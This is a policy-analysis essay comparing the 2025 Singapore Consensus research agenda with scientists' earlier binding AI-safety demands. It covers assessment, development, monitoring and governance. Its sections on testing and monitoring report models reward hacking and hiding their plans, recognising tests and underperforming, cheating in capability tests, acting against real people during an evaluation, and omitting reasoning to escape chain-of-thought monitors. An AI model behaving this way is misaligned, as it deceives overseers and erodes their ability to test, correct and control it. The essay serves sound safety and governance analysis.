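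The analogy works for sharing research, but it leaves out the regulator. Boeing and Airbus share safety information, but neither can sell an airliner until an aviation authority has certified it. Several members of the committee had wanted a similar system of compulsory approval for AI.

Song and colleagues relied for their theory on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), published the same month as the conference. Its 22 authors included Bengio, Mindermann and two people who worked for the Safe AI Forum, which supports IDAIS. So people who helped scientists make binding demands in one setting were also working out what rivals could do together without such demands.

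Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of AI safety research are similar, and they looked for four risks:

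- The work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, because some safety techniques also make models more useful.
- It might help a rival catch up with the country in the lead.
- It might expose other national secrets. To estimate how much damage AI could do to a power grid, for example, researchers may need to know where the grid is weak.
- It might give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

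They then applied these tests to four areas in which people had already proposed or begun cooperation.

| Area | Example | Main risks | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's security, or a rival may build in a way to cheat | Less difficult |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Few, because partners write down what they all know already, but states may bend a standard to their own advantage | Less difficult |
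| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster for safety research | A partner may use it to build more capable models, or tamper with it | More difficult |
| Evaluations | Testing together whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Partners may reveal secrets, or techniques that improve a model | More difficult |

A country that shares its best methods for testing a rival's model may be showing the rival how to improve it, because testers try to find the most a model can do. Researchers found, for example, that models did much better on many tasks when told to think step by step, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products.

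Song and colleagues cite Bucknall and colleagues' paper when they name "certain" verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as promising areas for cooperation. This matches the paper's findings on verification and standards but is more optimistic than the paper about evaluations. It is not plainly wrong, since Bucknall and colleagues thought rivals could safely work together on less sensitive tests, such as whether a model produces false or biased content, and that the harder areas were still worth attempting. But the scientists' red lines concerned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and tests for weapons and cyberattacks are among the hardest to share.

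The paper measures only the risks of cooperation and does not estimate how much good each kind of research would do. A "suitable" area is therefore one where rivals risk little by cooperating, which may or may not be where research would benefit the world most.

The paper by Bucknall and colleagues also gives little support to the idea that rivals can cooperate only if they avoid rules. They ranked protocols among the easier areas for cooperation, though they warned that protocols could be more politicised than the others. These protocols may be voluntary or binding, and their examples include standards for reporting incidents and thresholds for unacceptable risk. They argued for work on verification partly because it could show whether states comply with international agreements, and they cited the Venice dialogue as a source of the proposal. Mutual interest can explain why the committee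 emphasised certain research but not, on its own, why it excluded policy.

A better reason might be that a conference of researchers could build on existing working relationships, while one about rules would have needed governments that barely talked to each other about AI. Since 2017, researchers in China have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. The American and Chinese governments had done much less together. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

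### Launch and reception

At the launch, Tegmark presented the text as an answer to the Paris summit. He told Davies (2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*) that the summit had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and he thought Singapore's government had been clever to show otherwise. He argued that companies could discuss their safety concerns without sharing their "secret sauce", and that even rival governments don't want nuclear accidents in each other's countries. Xue Lan, the committee member from Tsinghua, called the text a promising sign of shared commitment "in an era of geopolitical fragmentation".

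Tegmark's comparison with Paris is overstated. Governments in Paris had disagreed about a declaration they were supposed to sign, whereas the experts in Singapore spoke for themselves and agreed on what to study. Their agreement is little evidence of whether the American government had changed its mind.

In the same interview, Tegmark said he hoped governments would start to treat AI like biotechnology, where each country has safety standards and new drugs must pass trials before they are sold. This is a demand for approval before release, which the planning committee's text, published the same day, did not include. At least one of the committee's eight members therefore still wanted binding rules.

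Reporters noticed the omission but gave it little attention. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* said political questions were "intentionally left out" but gave no reason. Others were more interested in Singapore as the host. AI Safety Newsletter pointed to its close ties with both the United States and China, and Damazo-Santos (2025), in *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table*, described the country as quietly positioning itself as a neutral hub.

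The ministers' meeting that Teo had mentioned took place behind closed doors on 28 May. Technical experts presented the three research areas of the Singapore text to ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations. *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (Teo, 2025) lists impact assessments, incident reporting and digital literacy among the topics discussed. Participants also stressed the need for joint research by industry and academia, with government funding and incentives for safety-focused development.

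Incident reporting had been on the scientists' list since October 2023, but the summary mentions it as a practical next step, not as a duty for developers. Registration, licensing and safety cases don't appear. A chair's summary is a cautious document, and someone may have raised these measures in private. But the research was supposed to lead to a policy discussion, and that discussion, at least in public, produced mainly a call for more research.

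A year later, at the second conference, the organisers sounded relieved. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) recalled talking with Tegmark that morning about how "unexpectedly" timely their work had proved. She said momentum had begun to shift and they were well placed to use it. They had evidently not expected this shift so soon when they met in April 2025.

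## The Singapore research agenda: assessment, development and control

Song and colleagues sorted technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment means finding out how likely a system is to cause harm and how bad it would be. Development means building a system that behaves as people intend. Control means monitoring a finished system and intervening when it misbehaves. They call this defence in depth, an engineering term for using several safeguards so that each can catch what the others miss.

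Suppose each of three safeguards misses one dangerous fault in ten. If they miss faults for unrelated reasons, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But if they share the same weakness, as many as one in ten could get through, the same as with a single safeguard. The benefit of combining assessment, development and control therefore depends heavily on their failing for different reasons.

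The borders between the areas are loose. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to control if "the system" means the language model alone, and to development if it means the model together with its filter. (The caption to Song and colleagues' own diagram puts this example in different areas, apparently by mistake.)

### What assessment measures

Companies already use risk assessments to decide whether to release a model, and some laws require them to. Song and colleagues thought the tests available in 2025 could not rule out any given harmful ability.

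The most common way to assess a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. That score may be a poor guide to how the model will do in a real office or laboratory. Researchers who tested the "values" of AI systems got very different results depending on simple details of the experiment. An audit is a broader examination, often by outsiders, and may include benchmarks. Song and colleagues wanted tests that update automatically. They also wanted testers to keep their materials secure, because a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to do well on them.

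Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model can do things like break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. A tester who finds nothing may have asked in the wrong way. One system readily gave instructions for building bombs when people put the request in code, and researchers discovered this only after its release. Testers also try to measure a model's *propensity*, meaning how often it does the harmful things it can do. This is harder because propensity can change with the situation, and nobody can test every situation.

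Researchers assess loss of control by testing both for abilities that would help a system escape human control, such as evading oversight, acquiring money and computing power, or doing AI research, and for how often models use them against their developers' wishes. Nobody has observed a full loss of control, so researchers must infer its likelihood from the separate abilities it would require. Song and colleagues found growing evidence of these abilities but thought them still insufficient for a loss of control. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still described this work as closer to prediction than to an empirical science.

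An *uplift study* measures how much an AI system helps people. Researchers give the same task to two groups, only one of which can use the system. If 30 of 100 novices succeed with the system and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. This measure is much more relevant to a regulator than a benchmark score, because a model may answer difficult biology questions and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. But such a study needs many volunteers, and by the time it ends the developer may have a better model. For dangerous tasks, researchers also have to test a harmless substitute or only the planning stage, and then judge how well the result applies to the dangerous task.

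Forecasting is meant to find harms that have not happened yet. Song and colleagues list scenario planning, event trees (diagrams of what could follow from a fault) and structured ways of combining experts' estimates. Engineers have long used these techniques in nuclear safety and aircraft control, but their use in AI was rare. AI forecasters lack the long accident records of those industries, though usage data may partly make up for this. The 2026 edition cites a study of posts on a ChatGPT forum, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it.

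Song and colleagues called for secure infrastructure for outside testers. Ideally, it would be "double-blind", meaning that the evaluator cannot copy the model and the developer cannot see exactly which tests the evaluator runs. They thought this was technically possible, but the engineering problems were still open, as was the question of how much access each kind of test requires.

In 2025 Song and colleagues discussed secure evaluation mainly as a way to protect intellectual property and keep tests confidential. Later tests at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed that the infrastructure must also protect people outside the test. AISI gave AI agents internet access for a cybersecurity evaluation, to imitate the tools of a real attacker, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes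 how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

### Measurement error and the safety margin

Song and colleagues also wanted research on the measurements themselves, which they call metrology. They distinguish three ways a test can go wrong. It may measure test-taking skill instead of the ability in question, give a correct result in the laboratory that does not hold in real use, or fail to capture an abstract quality such as deception. Counting false statements, for example, does not separate lies from mistakes. The insurance industry has good methods for risks with a price, but these work badly when several risks interact or when the damage is hard to express in money.

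The less precise a test is, the further below a limit a developer has to stop. Suppose a government forbids any model that can complete more than 60% of a large pool of realistic hacking tasks, and a developer tests its model on a random sample of 25. For a model exactly at the limit, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 25), or about 10 percentage points. To be 95% sure of catching such a model, the developer has to allow a margin of about 1.6 times that, or 16 points. The testers also suspect that they are failing to bring out some of the model's ability, perhaps 10 points' worth. The developer must then stop at a score of 60 − 16 − 10 = 34%.

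| Test | Allowance for chance | Allowance for ability the testers miss | Score at which the developer must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tasks | 16 points | 10 points | 34% |
| 400 tasks | 4 points | 10 points | 46% |
| 400 tasks and better testing methods | 4 points | 2 points | 54% |

A model that can really do 50% of the tasks is within the limit. Its developer would probably still have to stop if it used the crudest test, but could almost certainly go ahead if it used the best one. The table also shows that adding tasks helps only up to a point. Sixteen times as many tasks cut the allowance for chance to a quarter, but they don't reduce the amount of ability that testers fail to bring out, so a test can give consistent results that are still wrong.

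In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues called for large safety margins and added that better tests would allow smaller ones. Song and colleagues justify research with the same argument, that better metrology would reduce "the need for large safety margins".

Research on measurement also supports regulation. More precise tests would make it cheaper for companies to comply with a given limit, so even a company that dislikes regulation has a reason to support the research. In *Strengthening global AI safety*, officials from Singapore's IMDA connected the work to an OECD project that compares AI systems with human abilities, so governments had begun to take an interest too.

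### Building the system: a hospital's repair agent

For development, Song and colleagues borrow four steps from safety engineering: specification, validation, design and verification. These steps could apply, for example, when a hospital wants an AI agent to repair faults in its appointment software.

The *specification* states what the agent should do. The hospital might choose "make all the automated tests of the software pass", because a computer can check that thousands of times during training. But the agent could also pass the tests by writing code that returns the expected answers without fixing the fault. This is reward hacking, where a system gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Song and colleagues describe a real model that looked for flaws in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and found solutions that passed the tests without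 solving the problems. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them.

Adding more rules would help the hospital only until the agent found another gap, so Song and colleagues also suggest "assistance games", in which a system starts out uncertain about what a person wants and infers it from what the person does. This uncertainty gives the system a reason to ask before doing something odd. But people's wishes change, depend on the situation and sometimes contradict each other, so there may be no consistent set of wishes for the system to learn.

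*Validation* is checking that the specification is what people need. The hospital might specify that no two patients may have the same appointment. The agent could comply by always cancelling whichever booking was made later, but then patients who had booked a specialist months ahead might lose their places to people who had booked a day before them. Doctors, managers and patients may also disagree about who should get the appointment. Song and colleagues think such disagreement cannot be eliminated, but that developers could borrow from institutions that people already accept for settling disputes, such as voting.

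*Design* covers the choice of training data, the training itself and how the system's parts fit together. Song and colleagues think risk generally rises with a system's autonomy, the breadth of what it can do and its skill in a given field. Systems that have all three are the hardest to control. The hospital could have a person approve each change to the software, remove knowledge of dangerous viruses that the agent will never need, or use a weaker model for simple repairs. Each measure makes the agent somewhat safer, but often less useful or more expensive to run, so a company under pressure from competitors may skip them.

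Researchers have made some progress on removing dangerous knowledge from models. In 2025 the evidence about harmful material in training data was mixed, since including it sometimes made the finished system safer and sometimes less safe. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment that filtered out text about biological hazards before training. The resulting model was over ten times more resistant to learning the material later than models treated with the usual methods after training. This is especially useful for open models, which anyone can train further. Researchers don't yet know which other abilities filtering works for.

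*Verification* means checking the finished system against its specification. A mathematical proof could show that the repaired software never gives two patients the same appointment, as long as the proof's assumptions are true. No one can yet prove anything comparable about a frontier model's behavior. Testers instead try to provoke failures or study the model's internal workings. They can also check their methods on "model organisms", models in which researchers have planted a fault, much as medical researchers give mice a disease to try out a treatment. If a method misses the planted fault, testers should not trust it to find faults no one knows about.

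The order of the steps matters because verification can't correct a bad specification. If the specification requires only that all software tests pass, an agent can meet it by cheating on the tests, and a verifier who checks only that requirement will approve the agent.

### Monitoring, off-switches and guardrails

Control begins with fairly ordinary tools. A company can monitor users for signs of misuse, filter a model's inputs and outputs, and keep records of what agents do. If something goes wrong, it can replace the system's decision with a safe one or turn the system off. An off-switch can be hard to build because a system may run on many computers at once, or may be driving a car when someone presses the button, in which case a safer system has to take over. Requiring a person to approve every important decision works only if there are few enough decisions for the person to think about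 each one.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms would be built into computer chips and could, for example, block unauthorised jobs. Song and colleagues thought that these mechanisms might one day let countries verify compliance with an international agreement. The main obstacle was the engineering work of building the mechanisms and installing them in data centres.

These tools may not be enough for systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Researchers working on *scalable oversight* look for ways for weaker systems to supervise stronger ones. They might give the supervisor more computing power, or have strong systems debate each other in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that each will point out the other's errors. Song and colleagues warned that this might not work for systems far beyond human ability.

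Song and colleagues also invoke Ashby's law, a 1950s principle that a controller generally needs to be at least as complex as the thing it controls. If the law applies to AI, then beyond some level of capability people can no longer control a system, even with help. This is hard to reconcile with the hopes for scalable oversight, and the paper leaves the tension unresolved. It calls for research on how to express the law in measurable terms, which seems sensible, because the limit can't be located from the law's general form.

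Another approach is to use a guardrail that has no goals of its own. Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would only estimate the probability that an action breaks a safety rule. If the hospital's agent proposed to delete old appointment records, the guardrail might estimate that probability at 5% and block the action because the hospital had set the maximum at 1%. A low maximum blocks many harmless actions, so people will be tempted to raise it. The safety rules can also be as badly written as any other specification. Bengio's proposal partly allows for this by having the guardrail consider every plausible interpretation of the rules.

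Song and colleagues extend control beyond any single system to the world around it:

- *Data and model tracking*: watermarks and other marks can help people recognise AI-generated content or find out where a model came from. People can remove some of these marks, but investigators also use fingerprints even though criminals can wear gloves.
- *Agent identification*: a website could check which agent it is dealing with and who is responsible for it.
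- *Hardware tracking*: governments could follow the legal and illegal distribution of AI chips.
- *Incident records*: companies and countries could pool reports of serious failures.
- *Societal resilience*: institutions should be able to cope when AI fails or someone misuses it. A hospital with resilient procedures can still book appointments on paper.

Societal resilience took up only one paragraph in 2025, and in the second edition became an area of its own.

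### Models that recognise tests

Song and colleagues mentioned in 2025 that AI systems may act differently when they infer that they are in a simulation. They made the point in a short passage on the theory of agents, far from the pages on testing. This behavior has since become one of the main problems in testing.

Models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that when the testing organisation Apollo Research examined Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. These remarks were so frequent that Apollo concluded its results could not be reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Models can also represent the difference internally without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models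 could distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use in every model. It scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. This finding does not show that the models act on the difference.

In the hacking example, testers have to allow for more missed ability if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning it can tell when it is being tested. A model that underperforms whenever it recognises a test will do so on 400 tasks as well as on 25, so a larger test doesn't help. Cheating distorts results in the opposite direction, because a model that finds a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have. AISI has caught models trying to cheat in capability tests. In one case a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, and the model kept trying until it triggered a security alert. Testers can't assume that the two distortions cancel out, because they may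 affect different models and different tasks.

The obvious remedy is to make tests look more like real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures how well models recognise tests and how easy each test is to recognise, so that evaluators can find and replace the most recognisable ones. But better models will probably notice subtler clues, so evaluators may have to keep replacing tests indefinitely.

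This is where defence in depth should help. If a model behaves well only during tests, monitoring in real use might still catch it.

### Visible reasoning as a monitoring tool

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can check this text for bad intentions as well as bad actions. Reading it can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. A group of researchers that included Bengio recommended such monitoring in July 2025, but Korbak, Balesni and colleagues already called it a "new and fragile opportunity" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). Song and colleagues had also warned that the text does not always show how a model reached its answer.

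*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, measures how well such monitoring works by multiplying the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of harmless behaviour that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of harmless behaviour scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that raises the alarm every time scores zero, because it clears no harmless behaviour. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of OpenAI's monitorability tests to the public in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. This is the kind of safety work that Song and colleagues hoped rivals would share.

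In May 2026, AISI warned that oversight of AI systems was likely to weaken unless someone intervened. It based this on 25 interviews with experts for the report introduced in its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

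One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down, since a monitor that reads this reasoning can't check work the model does without writing. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

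Models have also become better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to. Earlier research by OpenAI was more encouraging, finding that models were surprisingly bad at this, especially when they reasoned for longer. AISI's results partly agree, since recent models still struggle to do it consistently over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested models only with explicit instructions to leave things out, so its results don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

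A model that has to write down its reasoning to do a task may still omit something important. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) examines how a single detail, such as a hint in a question or a laboratory value in a patient's file, affected a model's answers with and without written reasoning. A good monitor should be able to tell from the written reasoning whether that detail was a key factor. This was sometimes impossible, even when the model needed the written reasoning to do the task.

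*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold. In defence in depth, by contrast, a single working safeguard is enough. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 59% of the time.

Problems in development can also weaken control. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that a badly chosen reward can make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. A poor specification can therefore both cause bad behaviour and help hide it from monitoring. Shared weaknesses of this kind make three safeguards little more effective than one.

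Monitoring still works much of the time. In October 2026, Rein pointed out in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents had left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs, because current systems are still fairly bad at concealing what they do. AISI also considers monitoring useful, but its results came only seven months after its warning, so developers may not have long to find other methods.

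### Safety cases as a research problem

Song and colleagues wanted a safety case to cover a system's whole life, all of its safeguards, and how these interact with each other and with the outside world. The evidence would include test results, verification and monitoring.

The findings of 2026 make such a case harder to write. A developer who argues that a model cannot cause serious harm relies on capability tests, which are less convincing if the model can recognise them. A developer who argues that safeguards would stop the model in time often relies on monitoring. Developers could once have used good monitoring to make up for weak tests, but may now have to account for weaker tests and weaker monitoring in the same document.

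Researchers are looking for other kinds of evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a sketch of a safety case for a model's alignment that relies on debate between AI systems. The safety case would use scalable oversight as evidence, so it would be only as strong as that oversight. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues noted that developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and that nobody has verified whether the supervising systems are aligned.

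## What became of each governance demand in the Singapore text

By September 2024 the scientists had asked governments and companies for more than a dozen measures. Most of these have a recognisable counterpart in the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, but none of the counterparts would impose an obligation on anyone.

The Singapore Consensus never mentions registering or licensing AI systems, liability for harm, or whistleblowers, and it does not specify a share of research spending. But the same concerns often appear under technical names, so a search for those words alone would overstate how much was dropped. The table gives the closest passage for each demand. A demand counts as a research problem if successful research would supply most of what the scientists had wanted from it, and as weaker if the Singapore Consensus still calls for someone to act, but less forcefully. The rest count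 as dropped, even where related research might help somewhat.

| Demand, 2023–2024 | Closest passage in the 2025 text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of models and training runs, monitoring of data centres | Hardware that reports who is running what, tracking of AI chips, hidden marks that reveal a model's origin | Research problem |
| White-box audits | Secure ways to give auditors access, and how much access each test needs | Research problem |
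| Mandatory safety cases | Better methods and evidence for safety cases | Research problem |
| Red lines, and rules that take effect at capability milestones | Technical "red lines" and risk thresholds | Research problem |
| Shutdown of a dangerous system and all its copies | Off-switches, and systems that do not resist shutdown | Research problem |
| Security against state hackers | Containment and protection against theft | Research problem |
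| If-then commitments | Ways to assess companies' risk-management frameworks | Research problem |
| Incident reporting | Voluntary sharing of information about serious incidents | Weaker |
| A third of AI research budgets for safety | "Accelerated investment", with no figure | Weaker |
| Readiness to license | None, though chips might block jobs that fail authentication | Dropped |
| Government power to pause development | None, though the same chips might halt a job | Dropped |
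| Liability | None, though logs might show what went wrong | Dropped |
| Whistleblower protection | None, though companies need ways to escalate concerns internally | Dropped |
| Market access that depends on an audit of national rules | None, though chips might help to verify international agreements | Dropped |

Some of these entries are debatable. For instance, one could fairly say that liability survives as research towards "accountability infrastructure", although even perfect records of what an AI system did would not make its developer pay for the damage. Perfect off-switches, by contrast, would let people shut down a dangerous system.

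### From rules to research problems

The scientists had wanted registration so that governments could see which powerful models existed in their countries. Song and colleagues hope to get similar information from computing hardware. But in their account, the compute provider, typically a cloud company, learns what is running, and they do not ask it to tell a government. The second edition is a little closer to the old demand, since Bengio and colleagues name regulators among those who could rely on such reports.

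For open models, the research could make registration more practical. The Ditchley Park signatories wanted registration to cover copies and derivatives, but a regulator who finds an unregistered copy on a server first has to work out which model it came from. Developers can plant marks for this purpose, such as a slight bias in the words a model generates or a pattern in its weights. Researchers still need to find out how well these marks survive further training.

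The Singapore committee reopened a question about audits that most of its members had already answered. The *Science* paper had specified what access auditors should get, but a year later the right level of access for each kind of test was an open research problem. In Song and colleagues' ideal arrangement, evaluators cannot reach a model's parameters directly. This can be compatible with white-box access, though it looks like the opposite, because an auditor could analyse the model's internals on a secure machine and take away only the results. But the engineering was unfinished, and in the meantime an auditor with no legal right of access gets only what the company chooses to give.

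Song and colleagues describe a safety case as a way for a developer to demonstrate convincingly that its system is safe. They don't specify whom the developer has to convince, whereas the IDAIS signatories in Venice had named the domestic authorities.

Red lines became milder in a similar way. The IDAIS signatories in Beijing had written that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously. Song and colleagues write only that a system that could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks "may be considered an unacceptable risk", without saying who would decide. They call thresholds "useful markers for further intervention", which is probably fair, since nobody could yet measure these limits precisely. In the 2026 edition, thresholds "serve as early warnings or red lines".

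The Ditchley signatories wanted governments to be able to terminate a dangerous system and every copy of it. Song and colleagues address the technical side of this, including how to build powerful systems that let an authorised user shut them down. An off-switch only stops a system that is already running, and a company could still train another, so the power to pause development has its own row in the table.

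For if-then commitments, the research might be progress. Song and colleagues assume that companies have risk-management frameworks and want to find out whether these work, for example when one person makes a mistake. They add that researchers can find this out only to the extent that companies are open about how they manage risks. They propose "reporting infrastructure" as a remedy but don't ask that companies be required to use it.

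### Requests with less force behind them

In the October 2023 paper, Bengio and colleagues called on regulators to require incident reporting. Song and colleagues wrote that companies or countries "may find it in their interest" to share information about serious incidents, as aircraft manufacturers voluntarily do with accident data.

A company also has a good reason not to keep careful incident records. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that lawyers commonly advise companies against writing dangers down, because an opposing lawyer can use the document in court. A company that keeps records while its rivals keep none is therefore collecting evidence against itself. A legal duty to keep records would largely remove this disadvantage, since it would apply to the rivals too. Casper and colleagues also describe Bing Chat, a Microsoft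 assistant that sometimes threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on their causes.

All three authors worked on or signed the scientists' joint documents. Casper helped coordinate the writing in Singapore two months after their paper came out, Krueger had co-written the *Science* paper, and Hadfield-Menell had signed the statement at Ditchley Park.

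The earlier texts asked for 33% of AI research budgets to go to safety. Song and colleagues give no figure and write instead that research needs accelerated investment "to keep pace with commercially driven growth in system capabilities". A company that spends 2% of its AI research budget on safety could double both that amount and the rest of the budget and say that it had kept pace, although safety's share would still be 2%.

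### Demands with no counterpart

Song and colleagues come closest to licensing with chips that might block a training run if it fails an authentication check. These chips could enforce a licence or a pause very effectively, but someone would still have to decide which runs pass, and Song and colleagues do not say whether that would be a government, a chip maker or a cloud company.

The choice matters because whoever holds that power could use it against competitors or critics. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) urge caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement. One safeguard they suggest is requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

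Song and colleagues' proposals could supply some of the evidence needed for liability claims. They want better logs of what AI agents do and better tools for tracing a system's behaviour to particular features of its inputs, though they warn that current tracing tools are often unreliable. A victim could use such evidence in court but would first have to obtain it. The European liability directive, which the Commission was planning to withdraw, would have helped victims do so.

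The Singapore text does not mention whistleblowers. Song and colleagues write that when a company discovers worrying behaviour in its system, the risk depends partly on whether the company has a process for escalating the issue to senior leaders. Whistleblower protection is for cases in which escalation fails because those leaders don't want to know.

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They concluded that whistleblower programmes work better if they pay rewards, protect the people who report, accept anonymous reports, give advice, and have enough staff and money. An internal escalation process need not offer any of these. Because the cases are all of whistleblowers, they are weaker evidence about what would have persuaded people who kept quiet.

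### The person, the deadline and the penalty

A duty specifies who must act, by when, and what happens if they don't. The Beijing demand for registration specified all three, since governments were to impose it on developers immediately or their countries would lose access to global markets.

The matching research topic in the Singapore text is how to design hardware that reports what is running on it and how to fit that hardware into data centres. Any team may work on this, but none is required to, so a lack of success by 2035 would not break any rule. Developers could then still be training models that no government knows about.

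The loss of deadlines may matter most in practice. Many of the earlier duties had to be met before a model was trained further or released, when a government could still refuse permission. Research is not tied to any one model, so researchers may develop a good test for a dangerous ability after models with that ability are already on sale.

The earlier texts were also sometimes incomplete on these points. The October paper set no penalty for failing to register, and the request for a third of research budgets was only an appeal. Those demands changed less between 2024 and 2025 than the demand for safety cases, for which the Venice signatories had specified the developer, the timing and a possible consequence.

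### One model under both sets of texts

Suppose a red line forbids any system that can carry out all ten stages of an attack on a power company's network by itself, and the early-warning threshold is six stages. Halfway through training, an AI company's new model completes seven.

| Step | *Science* paper and Venice statement | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer must register the model and give the government key information about it | Nobody has to report anything, though hardware might tell a cloud company what it is running |
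| Testing | The developer must test regularly and give outside auditors access to the model's internals | The developer decides what to test and whom to let in, while researchers work on better tests |
| The model completes seven stages | Stricter rules take effect automatically, and the developer must write a safety case | If the company has a process for it, staff tell senior leaders, who decide what to do |
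| Review | Government experts and outside auditors must examine the safety case | Researchers can offer better methods for writing a safety case, but nobody has to write or read one |
| The safety case is unconvincing | Where the state requires expert approval, the developer must stop training and may not release the model | The developer decides whether to go on |
| After release | The developer must monitor the model, report incidents and answer for foreseeable harm | The developer may share information about incidents |

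At the third step, Song and colleagues also suggest that a company discovering a global risk of criminal misuse in a new system may find it in its interest to inform others so that they can prepare. It might well do so if the danger came from a rival's model, but if the model were its own, it would be announcing a problem with a product it hopes to sell.

The right-hand column still leaves a company with duties, but they come from outside the Singapore text. Song and colleagues note that existing regulations and company commitments already require rigorous risk assessment, and in Europe the AI Act would apply. The left-hand column describes only proposals.

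### Rules that need better tools

The scientists had acknowledged in *Science* that automatic rules depend on good tests. If testers elicit only five of the seven stages from the model, it stays below the threshold and the strict rules don't apply. A better test would help more here than a stricter law, and Song and colleagues asked for better tests.

Several other demands faced the same difficulty in 2025. Legislators had no established capability thresholds to write into a statute. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which reports on a survey of 166 experts and a public consultation from August to October 2024, states that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

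Audits may also miss later changes to a model. If auditors approve a model with a filter against requests for attack code, the company could later remove the filter or switch to another version, and the regulator might never find out. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), one of the sources for the Singapore draft, lists two problems as unsolved, namely how to confirm that the system in use is the one that passed and how to make sure that its safeguards stay attached. It was also unclear whether auditors could steal a model's weights during an audit.

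The case for doing research first is strongest for agreements between states. Song and colleagues hoped hardware mechanisms could help verify such agreements. The Beijing signatories had wanted an international audit of each country's rules, but a country can have excellent rules and fail to enforce them, so inspectors would need to examine the computing itself.

Baker and colleagues divided that job into two tasks for inspectors: confirming that developers use their declared computing clusters as they say they do, and confirming that nobody has undeclared ones. From a literature review and 18 expert interviews, they identified six ways to do this. Three rely on chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They thought that states could eventually become confident in such checks, but that cheaters could probably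 get around the hardware until researchers made substantial progress.

They also thought that American and Chinese lawmakers were backing off from ambitious rules because each country feared falling behind the other. If each could check what the other was doing, that fear would be a weaker reason to leave AI unregulated. Research on verification might therefore make some binding rules acceptable to governments that would otherwise refuse them.

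This defence applies to only some of the demands in the table. A register, a duty to report incidents and protection for whistleblowers mainly need a statute and an office to run them. Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that China, the EU and South Korea already had rules on model registration, and that China and the EU protected whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as ready to implement, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Song and colleagues discussed chips that still needed years of engineering but left out whistleblower programmes, which states could have started using at once.

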